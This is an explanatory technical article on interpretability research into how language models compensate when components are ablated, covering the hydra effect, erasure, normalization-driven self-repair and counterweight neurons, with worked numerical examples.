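When researchers ablate the name movers in GPT-2 small, some later heads copy "Mary" more strongly and others suppress it less. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar responses, which they named the hydra effect, in a model more than fifty times larger, on prompts that call for a fact. They had set out to automate ablation studies and became interested in how the network's computations changed under repeated ablations.

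### The experiment

The model has seven billion parameters and 32 layers, and follows the design and training recipe of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. It was trained without dropout, so the explanation Wang and colleagues suggested for backup heads cannot apply to it.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built in 2022 to test methods of editing the facts stored in a model. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should continue with "baseball".

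The experiments ablated one whole layer at a time, either an attention layer with all its heads or an MLP layer. They replaced the layer's output only at the last token of the prompt, so its outputs at earlier positions did not change. The replacement outputs came from 15 other prompts in the dataset, and averaged over these, the ablated layer's direct effect was close to zero.

The Mary and John experiments compared two specific answers. McGrath and colleagues instead followed the logit of whichever token the intact model gave the highest probability. They subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary, so a rise shared by every token would not count.

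For each prompt, they first ran the intact model and computed every layer's direct effect on that token. They then ablated one layer, reran the model and recomputed all the direct effects. Comparing the two runs showed which later layers had changed their contribution and by how much.

### Layer 18 and layer 20

In this model, direct effects usually exceeded total effects, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. A layer could therefore have a large direct effect even though ablating it changed the output little. Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing an entire layer was too drastic to give clean results, but when they ablated single heads in other models, many heads also showed no clear correlation between the two measures, including some with large direct effects.

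McGrath and colleagues looked at individual prompts to find out what was reducing the total effect. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, which normally made a large contribution to the predicted token. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers, which had been lowering the token's logit, now lowered it less.

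The other attention layers may have changed little because they ignore layer 18. Alternatively, layer 20 may also have supplied other information that layer 18 normally passes on, so the layers after layer 20 received nearly their usual input. McGrath and colleagues note that only experiments with several ablations at once could tell these possibilities apart.

The extra contribution from layer 20 is the hydra effect in the strict sense. The MLP layers usually lower the logit, which McGrath and colleagues call "erasure" because it cancels part of what earlier layers wrote. Rushing and Nanda later called the loss of this cancellation after an ablation "anti-erasure."

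This resembles the division between backup heads and negative heads in GPT-2 small, but it is coarser. An attention layer's direct effect is the sum of its heads' direct effects. Layer 20's contribution could have grown because one of its heads copied the answer more strongly, or because a head like GPT-2 small's 10.7 suppressed the answer less, and measurements of whole layers cannot distinguish the two.

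### The compensatory effect

McGrath and colleagues combined the responses of all later layers into one number:

compensatory effect = (sum of changes in direct effect over later attention layers) + (sum of changes in direct effect over later MLP layers)

Each change is the layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the intact run. If an attention layer is ablated, its paired MLP layer also counts, because it runs afterwards.

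Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attention layer adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball". Ablating it raises the contribution of the later attention layers from 0.5 to 1.0 and that of the later MLP layers from −1.6 to −0.7. The compensatory effect is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0.

This is nearly the same quantity as Rushing and Nanda's self-repair, except that McGrath and colleagues held the scale of the final normalization fixed, so their figure leaves out anything that normalization contributes.

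### How much of the loss the later layers make up

McGrath and colleagues computed the direct and compensatory effects for every layer on all 1,209 prompts. They then fitted a straight line between the two effects for each attention layer.

The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because early layers influence the answer through later layers. Very late layers have a direct effect, but few layers come after them to respond.

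In the layers between, the two effects were closely related. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. When layer 23 was ablated, later layers compensated more on prompts where it had contributed more to the predicted token.

The 92% measures how predictable the compensation is, not how large it is. The slope of the line is a better guide to its size. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so an extra unit of direct effect brought less than one extra unit of compensation. McGrath and colleagues estimate that in the middle layers, where the responses were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 1.0 to the logit on one prompt and 3.0 on another would lower the logit by about 0.3 on the first and 0.9 on the second.

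The corresponding figure for the name movers in GPT-2 small was almost nine tenths, but that experiment removed three heads instead of a whole layer, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model compensates more.

The balance between the attention and MLP responses changed with the depth of the ablated layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, later attention layers contributed more of the response. By layer 22, the MLP response tracked the direct effect considerably better than the attention response did, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers. The network has about as many attention layers as MLP layers after that point, so a shortage of attention layers does not explain the shift.

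McGrath and colleagues attribute the study's best-known number, the 92% at layer 23, to the hydra effect, but they use the name there for both responses together. Hardly any of the compensation at layer 23 came from a later attention layer taking over. The evidence for takeover comes from the individual examples, such as layer 20, and from the ablations of earlier layers.

Removing a whole layer is also a large disturbance, and later layers might respond to its size instead of to the information it removes. McGrath and colleagues did not test for this. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) did, in a vision model, using disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. Compensation there depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. The close fit at layer 23 suggests the same, although a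 layer's direct effect may be larger when its output is larger.

### A toy model of erasure and repair

McGrath and colleagues used a small model to show how two different mechanisms can both hide the effect of an ablation:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the information in the prompt, and x is the output of a component that passes it on unchanged, so x = u. The function f is the output of a later component, and y is the final output. The researchers asked which functions f would leave y unchanged when x is set to zero.

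One answer is erasure, f = −x. The second component cancels the first, and y is always zero. The other answer is repair, where f is 0 as long as x equals u and becomes u otherwise. The second component is inactive in the intact model and takes over when the first one fails. With u = 2:

| | x | f(x, u) | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
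| Repair, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Repair, x ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases x has a direct effect of 2, ablating it has a total effect of 0, and the compensatory effect is 2, so these three numbers cannot distinguish erasure from repair. The two differ in the second component's contribution in the intact model, which is −2 for erasure and 0 for repair. McGrath and colleagues could tell them apart because they recorded every layer's contribution both before and after the ablation.

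In the real model the compensation is only partial, which makes the difference between erasure and repair more important. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which a later component cancels 70% of what an earlier one adds. If the earlier component adds x = 2, the later one subtracts 1.4 and the output is 0.6. Ablating x lowers the output to 0. If instead the later component is inactive in the intact model and replaces 70% of x when x is missing, ablating x lowers the output from 2 to 1.4.

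The output falls by 0.6 in both cases, and both count as 70% compensation by McGrath and colleagues' measure, but the repairing network keeps most of its output while the erasing network loses all of it. Saying that later layers "restored" 70% of the lost logit fits repair but is misleading for erasure, because the later component had already removed that 70% in the intact model. The response at layer 23 is nearly all a reduction in erasure, so much of the contribution that seems to come back there was never reaching the output.

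The toy version of repair also works like a switch. If x falls only halfway, from 2 to 1, f jumps to 2 and the output rises to 3. McGrath and colleagues describe the real effects as approximately linear, but they compare different prompts, and a switch could also produce a straight line in that comparison. If the switch always supplied u, its response would be larger on prompts where u is larger. To detect a switch, one has to weaken a component gradually on the same prompt, as Gong and colleagues did with the name movers.

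### Erasure in the intact model

Erasure can only decrease if late MLP layers lower the predicted token's logit in ordinary runs, and other studies have found related behaviour. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that the final layer suppresses the correct answer in three sizes of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B. The attention heads in that layer add frequent tokens to the prediction, and the MLP layer pushes the residual stream toward an average over the training text. This makes the model less confident in whichever answer it had reached.

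In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for opposition between whole layers without limiting the search to one token's logit. They compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven open model families, each layer partly opposed the one before it, with an average similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

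This is probably not the same process as the erasure in the Chinchilla model. It occurs mostly between neighbouring layers and in the first two thirds of the network, while McGrath and colleagues found erasure in late MLP layers. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, even though GPT-2 small contains head 10.7, so a comparison of whole layers can miss a single suppressing head. But in both cases, later layers cancel part of what earlier layers wrote without any ablation.

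McGrath and colleagues note that erasure makes MLP layers harder to interpret. Researchers often try to describe a neuron by the kind of text that activates it, but a neuron that erases may have no such description because it responds to what the model is about to predict rather than directly to the text. Erasure also makes a layer's direct effect a poor guide to its influence, since later layers will undo part of that effect.

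### The name

In the best-known version of the myth, the Hydra grows two heads for each one that Heracles cuts off. McGrath and colleagues concede in a footnote that the comparison is inexact. Sometimes only one head in the network becomes more important, and the prediction still gets weaker on average. The name also suggests attention heads, which their experiment did not examine individually.

Ecologists already used the term for a process that harms individuals but increases the total population (*Infection-induced increases to population size during cycles in a discrete-time epidemic model*), which is closer to the myth. The equivalent in a language model would be an ablation that raises the logit of the predicted token. Rushing and Nanda saw this on some tokens, but McGrath and colleagues found that for layers past 13, compensation typically did not fully offset the ablation.

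### Whole layers and one kind of prompt

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that whole layers are probably too coarse to capture everything that happens. They could not determine which heads respond, what those heads detect in the residual stream, or whether the same heads respond on different prompts. They also left open how often the effect occurs on ordinary text.

The 1,209 prompts are all requests for a fact in the same format. They are a small part of Counterfact, which has 21,919 records according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). They are probably a set that an earlier study selected because GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, answers them correctly. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined a set of exactly that size from the same dataset.

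They concluded that many of its correct answers may not come from remembering the fact. For 510 of the prompts, the model could probably rely on a shortcut, such as guessing a person's birthplace from their name. In another count, 365 prompts were about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the fact. A larger model such as McGrath and colleagues' may know more of these facts, so the counts may not apply to it.

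If they do carry over in part, the prompts mix several ways of reaching an answer, which could affect the results. In their own experiments, Saynova and colleagues found that late MLP layers at the last token were critical when a model guessed or used a shortcut, while middle MLP layers mattered more when it recalled a fact exactly. McGrath and colleagues measured erasure in late MLP layers at the last token too, so the balance they found between attention and MLP responses might be different on prompts that require exact recall.

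## Normalization and erasure neurons on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text and found self-repair in all seven models they tested, the largest of them Llama-7B. Self-repair is therefore not limited to narrow kinds of prompt, such as sentences about Mary and John or requests for facts. Some of it came from later components, including a few neurons in the last MLP layer, and some came from the final normalization, which only rescales the residual stream.

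### Single heads on general text

Rushing and Nanda used text from The Pile, the public dataset that the Pythia models were trained on. They used a million tokens for each of the three Pythia models and for GPT-2 small and medium, and fewer for GPT-2 large and Llama-7B. At each position they computed every head's direct effect on the correct next token. They then resample-ablated one head, using an unrelated passage, and recorded the change in that token's logit. Like McGrath and colleagues, they subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary.

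Most heads add much to the correct logit at only a few positions. For each head, the researchers kept the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest, so that they would measure the loss of its main contribution instead of noise. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers of all seven models showed self-repair on average, while heads in early layers usually showed downstream breakage.

The repair was partial, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit a little on average. The amount of repair also varied widely between heads in the same layer, so the rough figure of 70% that McGrath and colleagues gave for middle layers does not apply to single heads.

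Self-repair for the same head also varied widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. Two showed self-repair on average, but the amount on individual tokens ranged from almost none to more than the head's whole direct effect. When it exceeded the direct effect, ablating a head that supported the right token raised that token's logit. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

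### How normalization restores part of a logit

Rushing and Nanda expected nearly all the self-repair to come from later heads and MLP layers, but in Pythia-1B they also found self-repair for heads in the last layer. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer run in parallel on the same input, so no head or MLP takes the output of the last layer's heads as input. Only the final normalization comes after them.

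That step divides the stream by a scale factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. The model then takes the dot product with the vector for a token. Leaving aside a constant,

logit = (stream · token vector) / S

Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by the head's new output minus its old one, and changes the scale factor to S′:

new logit = (stream · token vector + change in head output · token vector) / S′

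Researchers measure direct effects at the original scale, so the second dot product divided by S is the change in the head's direct effect. Taking out a factor of S/S′ gives

new logit = (S/S′) × (logit + change in direct effect)

Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablation removes the whole direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, meaning the stream has become about 2% shorter. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has changed its output. Self-repair is −0.31 − (−0.5) = 0.19, or 38% of the direct effect.

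The repair is large because normalization rescales the whole logit, most of which came from other components. It restores (S/S′ − 1) times the logit that remains after the ablation, here 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19. If the stream shrinks enough, normalization restores more than the head supplied. With these numbers, that happens when S/S′ exceeds 10/9.5, or about 1.053.

The rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it does not favour the right answer and cannot change which token ranks first. If a wrong token has a logit of 12 and the right one has 10, a factor of 1.02 adds 0.24 to the wrong token's logit and 0.2 to the right one's. The right token's logit recovers, but it falls 0.04 further behind. If the right token's logit is below the vocabulary average, and so negative, the same factor lowers it further.

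*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes how normalization also compensates when one component's output grows, by scaling down the contributions of all components. Researchers use gradients to estimate an ablation's effect with less computation than running it, but gradients include this compensation and so understate a component's importance. The paper corrects for this by treating the scale factor as a constant when computing the gradient.

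### Why ablation usually shrinks the stream

Normalization works as repair only if S is larger than S′. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M that they chose as a clear example. In the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, S was larger than S′ for 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

The components' outputs generally seem to point in similar directions. If a head's output lines up with the rest of the residual stream, removing it reduces the stream's norm. Replacing it with an output from unrelated text probably does too, since that output is unlikely to line up as closely. The pattern is stronger on tokens where the head has a high direct effect, because the other components are probably predicting the same token there.

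The geometry also accounts for much of the difference between the methods. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 100 and the head writes a vector of length 10, with a cosine similarity of 0.2 between them. The squared length of the sum is

100² + 2 × (100 × 10 × 0.2) + 10² = 10,500

so the stream's length is about 102.5. Zero ablation leaves 100, a ratio of 1.025. A resampled output of the same length but perpendicular to the stream leaves √10,100, or about 100.5, a ratio of 1.02. Resampling removes the alignment but puts back a vector of similar size, whereas zero ablation removes both. A mean output is usually shorter than a typical single output, because averaging cancels whatever varies, so mean ablation should often fall between the two.

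The choice of ablation method matters a great deal for some heads. Zero-ablating another last-layer head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct logit even when the head had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda report that removing a last-layer head can shorten the residual stream by around 5%, which is close to the break-even ratio in the example above. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other two methods did for one last-layer head, but all three methods had similar effects for another.

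### Normalization's share of the repair

For heads followed by other components, Rushing and Nanda had to separate the self-repair due to normalization from the rest. They added up the changes in direct effect for all later heads and MLP layers, measured at the original scale, and subtracted the total from the self-repair. They attributed the remainder to the final normalization.

Dividing this remainder by the head's direct effect gives an unreliable percentage. The table uses the formula above with a logit of 10 and a ratio of 1.02 throughout.

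| Direct effect removed | Change in logit | Self-repair | Share of direct effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1.84 | 0.16 | 8% |
| 0.5 | −0.31 | 0.19 | 38% |
| 0.1 | +0.10 | 0.20 | 198% |
| 0.01 | +0.19 | 0.20 | 1,998% |

The amount of repair hardly changes from row to row, but the percentage becomes very large as the direct effect approaches zero. A head can easily produce the bottom row by writing a long vector almost unrelated to the correct token. When Rushing and Nanda averaged the raw percentages over all tokens, the results reached thousands of percent, both positive and negative.

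They therefore kept only the top 2% of tokens for each head and clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. The average was then around 30% in many layers of most of the six models they analysed this way, which did not include Llama-7B.

The reported 30% average may differ from the true average because each share is capped between 0% and 100%. For example, if normalization's share were 150% on three tokens out of ten and −100% on the other seven, the true average would be −25%, but the capped average would be 30%. Negative shares were probably less common than that, given how often the scale factor fell in the example head. Even so, Rushing and Nanda say the reported 30% could partly reflect normalization giving back more than the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases. They treat the figure as evidence that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

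This figure is also a share of the head's direct effect, although their paper's introduction presents it as a share of the self-repair. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and the network makes up 0.6 of it, including 0.3 through normalization. Normalization then accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers lower the predicted token's logit, but lower it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head in the next-to-last layer, whose output the final MLP layer reads, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer compensated most for the ablation. For each token, they identified the neuron whose contribution to the correct token's logit increased most.

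In most cases this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, a pattern called anti-erasure. The MLP layer as a whole almost always raised that logit, so a layer can raise the correct token's logit overall even when some of its neurons lower it.

This experiment used tokens with strong repair and then the neuron that repaired most, so it illustrates strong repair but doesn't measure how common it is. Picking the neuron with the largest rise also favours neurons that started low. For a fairer measure, Rushing and Nanda chose one head with a large average direct effect in each of four models, and selected tokens by that head's direct effect rather than by repair.

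When a head in the next-to-last layer of Llama-7B was ablated, a single neuron in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. If all 11,008 neurons in that layer had compensated equally for the entire effect, each would have restored less than 0.01% of it.

The Llama-7B result is better evidence that a few neurons matter a lot than that those neurons work by erasure. In the other three models, the neurons that contributed most to self-repair typically had negative direct effects before the ablation. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron had a negative direct effect on average. The others must have contributed in another way, such as by supporting the correct token more strongly.

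Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of neurons in the final layer barely changed, and that the other 40% had mostly small changes that partly cancelled out. In Llama-7B, the neurons ranked from about 2,000th to 9,000th accounted for less than 15% of the total change, counting both increases and decreases. They often found that a few top neurons added up to nearly all of a layer's net repair, but this doesn't mean those neurons did all the repairing, because other neurons' increases and decreases may have offset each other.

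The neurons also differed from prompt to prompt. For the Pythia-160M head, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each selected token. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of these lists, though the same neurons often recurred within a single prompt. By contrast, GPT-2 small's head 10.7 suppresses almost any word that the model is about to repeat. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the repairing neurons may be related to "suppression neurons", each of which lowers the probability of a particular group of related tokens. If so, which neurons relax after an ablation would depend on which token the head had been promoting.

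### Why two later estimates are smaller

Two studies from 2026 found a smaller role for normalization. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it explained at most 4.5% of the response of the later neurons they examined. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's backup heads kept 81% of their growth in importance when normalization was held fixed. These results don't contradict the 30% figure, because the three percentages are shares of different quantities.

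| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention | Resample one head | Swap the signal in one or two neurons for that of the opposite answer | Set three heads to zero |
| Normalization studied | Final step | Final step | Every normalization in the model |
| Share of what | The ablated head's direct effect | The change in one later neuron's contribution | The backup heads' growth in importance |
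| Normalization's share | About 30%, after capping | At most 4.5% | About 19% |

Ahmad and colleagues asked how much of the change in a particular neuron rescaling could account for. This leaves out the effect of rescaling on the rest of the logit. In the earlier example, a ratio of 1.02 restored 0.19 of the correct token's logit. Suppose that in the same run a later neuron's contribution went from −0.1 to +0.1. Rescaling its original contribution would change it by 0.02 × −0.1 = −0.002, which is 1% of the size of the actual change and in the opposite direction. Normalization can therefore restore a good part of a logit even when it accounts for almost none of a neuron's change.

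Ahmad and colleagues also used a different intervention. They swapped a signal for its opposite, which replaces one vector with another, so the stream need not shrink. On true statements in two of the three models they checked, stronger swaps made the stream longer. The 4.5% figure comes from one of these cases, a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B under a swap four times the normal strength. The longer stream multiplied contributions by 0.89, which would have moved the neuron's contribution from −2.86 to about −2.55, but it actually rose to +4.08. A positive scale factor can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one, so something else must have produced most of the change. In half of the cases they tabulated, rescaling would have moved the neuron's contribution in the opposite direction from its actual change. Ahmad and colleagues do not dispute the earlier finding for ablations that delete a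 component's output, and they would still hold the scale fixed in such experiments.

Gong and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions changed when they deleted a head's output, first with the name movers intact and then with them removed. The difference is the head's growth in importance. They repeated this with every normalization's scale held at its value from the intact run. Average growth fell from 0.076 to 0.062 for the eight backup heads and from about zero to −0.030 for the other heads. Changes in the normalization scale had been inflating the growth of heads in general, and the backup heads stood out more clearly once the scale was fixed.

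Final normalization also can't explain much of the repair in the Mary and John task. It rescales the difference between two logits just as it rescales a single logit, but little difference remains once the name movers are removed. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the name movers supplied 2.52 of an intact logit difference of 2.57. Without them, and with nothing else changed, only 0.05 would remain. Increasing that by a few percent restores almost nothing, so the later heads had to change their output.

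Normalization could then amplify the new contributions, but probably not by much. Even if the final scale factor fell enough to give a ratio of 1.1, that would explain only about 0.15 of the backup heads' rise from 0.57 to 1.68. Normalization matters more in Rushing and Nanda's measurements because they tracked the correct token's whole logit, which can be many times larger than one head's contribution.

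### Models that run without normalization

A model without a changing scale factor would have no repair of this kind, so any remaining self-repair would have to come from later components. Researchers have trained small models from scratch without normalization. Larger models have generally needed it during training, so other researchers have removed it afterwards. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes doing this to GPT-2 small. The best resulting model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a copy that kept normalization and received comparable extra training.

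Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the changing scale factor with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. On text from The Pile, filtered to match GPT-2's training data, the final models' loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's.

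They also measured how far normalization distorts direct effects in GPT-2 small. For each head, they subtracted its output from the final stream, recomputed the scale and recorded the change in the correct logit. They compared this change with the usual direct effect, which assumes a fixed scale. The gap between the two equals the normalization part of the formula above when a head's output drops to zero and no other component responds.

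On average, the gap was 49% as large as the true change (confidence interval 30% to 66%). It was 58% in a copy that had the same amount of extra training but kept normalization, and zero in the model without normalization, as follows from the algebra.

The 49% supports the view that the final scale matters for single heads, but it isn't a second estimate of the 30%. It covers all tokens, not just those where a head has its highest direct effect. It also uses the size of the gap but not its sign, so cases where normalization worsens the loss add to the total instead of offsetting the repair. And because the calculation uses raw logits, it may include equal shifts in every token's logit, which don't affect the prediction.

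Baroni and colleagues did not test how later components respond to ablation in these models. Repeating Rushing and Nanda's experiment on them, with the copies that kept normalization as a control, would directly measure how much self-repair remains when the scale cannot change.

Removing normalization has other effects that would complicate the comparison. GPT-2 medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which write long vectors that shift all logits about equally. They affect predictions mainly by lengthening the residual stream, so that normalization shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less certain. Baroni and colleagues found that mean-ablating the three strongest of these neurons raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalization, which was also markedly overconfident. Less self-repair in such a model could therefore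 reflect other changes in how it makes predictions, as well as the missing rescaling.

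## Counterweights that act before anything is removed

Apart from rescaling by the final normalization, self-repair comes from later heads and neurons whose output changes after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues propose a single explanation for self-repair, which is that these components already respond to the earlier component in the intact model, usually by opposing it. On this view, their output changes because the ablation removes the signal they were responding to, not because they start doing something new. To test this, the researchers weakened and reversed an earlier component's signal in steps instead of deleting it.

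### Why one deletion cannot settle the question

In the toy model from McGrath and colleagues, y = x + f(x, u), the repairing component f is a switch that outputs 0 when x equals u and outputs u otherwise. The linear function f = u − x gives the same results in the two conditions that an ablation study compares. In the intact model, x = u and both functions equal 0. After a deletion, x = 0 and both equal u.

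The two versions differ when x is only partly weakened. At x = u/2 the switch has already fired, so the output is u/2 + u = 1.5u. The line supplies just the missing half, so the output stays at u. With u = 2:

| x | Switch: f | Switch: y | Line: f | Line: y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (intact) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 (half strength) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 (deleted) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the line version, the later component adds u and subtracts x in every run. In the intact model the two cancel, so the component looks inactive even though it is responding to x. A researcher who only compares the intact model with a full deletion can't distinguish this component from one that switches on only after a deletion.

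### A scale for partial ablation

Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of statements that differ only in the fact they assert, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France". The prompt asks the model whether the statement is true or false. In each model they identified one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict, which they call the core. They then described any activation of a core neuron by its dose, which can be written as

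dose = (activation − midpoint) / (intact activation − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's activations on the two statements. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint for both statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its activation on the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 2. Zero-ablating it on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 2)/(3 − 2) = −2, which reverses the neuron's normal signal and doubles it. On the false statement the dose is (0 − 2)/(1 − 2) = +2, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Zero ablation therefore pushes the model toward "false" on both statements, rather than removing the neuron's signal as intended.

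Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements. But the dose can be large for a pair with nearly equal activations, because the denominator is small. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as far as 5.1 from neutral. Resampling from the same task gives a dose near +1 if the other statement has the same truth value and near −1 if it has the opposite one.

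### Measuring a component inside a disturbed model

To find out how a later component responds, the researchers intervened twice. They first set the core to a chosen dose. With the core still at that dose, they replaced the later component's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, after setting the core to the same dose there too. The difference in the model's verdict is the component's contribution:

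contribution = (verdict margin with the core dosed) − (verdict margin with the core dosed and the later component's activation replaced)

The verdict margin is the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus the average for the wrong answer's tokens. A component's contribution is positive if it supports the right verdict at that dose and negative if it opposes it. The core has the same dose in both runs, so any harm from dosing it cancels out. Unlike a direct effect, the contribution includes the component's effects through later components.

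At dose 0 the core has the same activation on both statements, so a later component can only distinguish them using information from elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues call what it contributes at that point its "own" term. They propose that the rest of its contribution is proportional to the dose:

contribution = own + gain × dose

The gain measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through the later component, and in which direction. A component with a negative gain is a counterweight, because it works against the core's signal. One with a positive gain is a relay, because it passes the signal on. For a counterweight with an own term of 0.5 and a gain of −2:

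| Dose | Own | Gain × dose | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 (intact) | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| +½ | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −½ | 0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.5 | +2 | +2.5 |

According to the law, the component contributes 0.5 toward the right answer in both runs. In the intact model, its response of −2 to the core outweighs this, so overall it opposes the right answer by 1.5. At dose 0 that response is absent, and the component supports the right answer by 0.5. Researchers who compared only these two runs might reasonably conclude that the component had changed roles.

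A counterweight does not have to oppose the answer in the intact model. If its own term is 2 and its gain is −2, it contributes 0 at dose +1 and 2 at dose 0, as in the line version of the toy model with u = 2.

### The true-or-false experiments

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used 478 to 598 pairs per model, keeping only pairs where the model judged both sides correctly. The core was one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Reversing the core lowered the verdict margin by 53% to 57%.

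They selected the later components from the weights alone. For each one, they listed the tokens whose logits it raises most and those whose logits it lowers most, and kept it if either list included a word for truth or falsity in any language. For example, one neuron in Llama lowers the logits of "lie", "lies" and "lying", and one in Gemma raises the logit of "wrong". Most of the components were neurons, and the others were parts of an attention head's or an MLP layer's output. The researchers call them all directions.

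Of the 81 directions that come after a core neuron and so can respond to it, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. All 18 in Llama were counterweights, while Mistral had 11 counterweights and 8 relays. Of the other 13 directions, seven had gains near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

The Gemma neuron that raises "wrong" shows the pattern clearly. Its contributions on true and false statements summed to 2.14 against the right verdict in the intact model and 1.09 toward it when the core was fully reversed.

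To check the straight line, the researchers fitted it to each direction at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contribution at +½ and −½. The line explained from 65% (in Mistral) to 91% of the variation (R²) in these new measurements.

This version of the law gives each direction two own terms, one for true statements and one for false. It replaced a version with one own term, which did worse on Mistral's held-out doses than predicting each direction's average. If the researchers chose between the versions after seeing those results, the 65% for Mistral is somewhat inflated.

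They also used the weights to measure how closely the vector that the core writes matches the vectors that each direction reads, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Directions with a closer match tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the gain reflects existing connections in the network and isn't just a product of the experiment.

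The match does not depend on the gain's sign, so it does not distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also predicted the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the gain. These two quantities are hard to separate because, under the law, the intact contribution equals the own term plus the gain.

### How far the evidence reaches

The researchers chose directions that write words for truth and falsity, and these are more likely than most to affect a true-or-false verdict. The 68 of 81 is therefore not an estimate of how common such responses are among all neurons. Ahmad and colleagues say the ratio of counterweights to relays is also specific to this selection.

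The law also describes how single directions respond, but it doesn't show that these responses add up to the self-repair other researchers have measured. In the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, the responding directions restored only 6% to 11% of the margin lost when the core was dosed. In Llama, reversing the core moved the strongest counterweight from opposing the verdict by 0.10 to supporting it by 0.04, but reduced the model's total margin of 7.78 by 4.11.

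The responses follow a line only for doses between +1 and −1, the range between the core's activations on the two statements. Beyond −1, a full reversal, they level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines. Some of the most striking changes occur outside this range. The Qwen neuron whose change could not be explained by rescaling went from opposing the verdict by 5.7 to supporting it by 8.7 (true and false statements added together), but only at a dose of −7. At −1 it still opposed the verdict by about 1.0.

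The response is slightly curved even within the normal range. A quadratic through the same three fitted points had about a sixth of the line's squared error on the held-out doses. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows the response is smooth but does not establish that it is linear.

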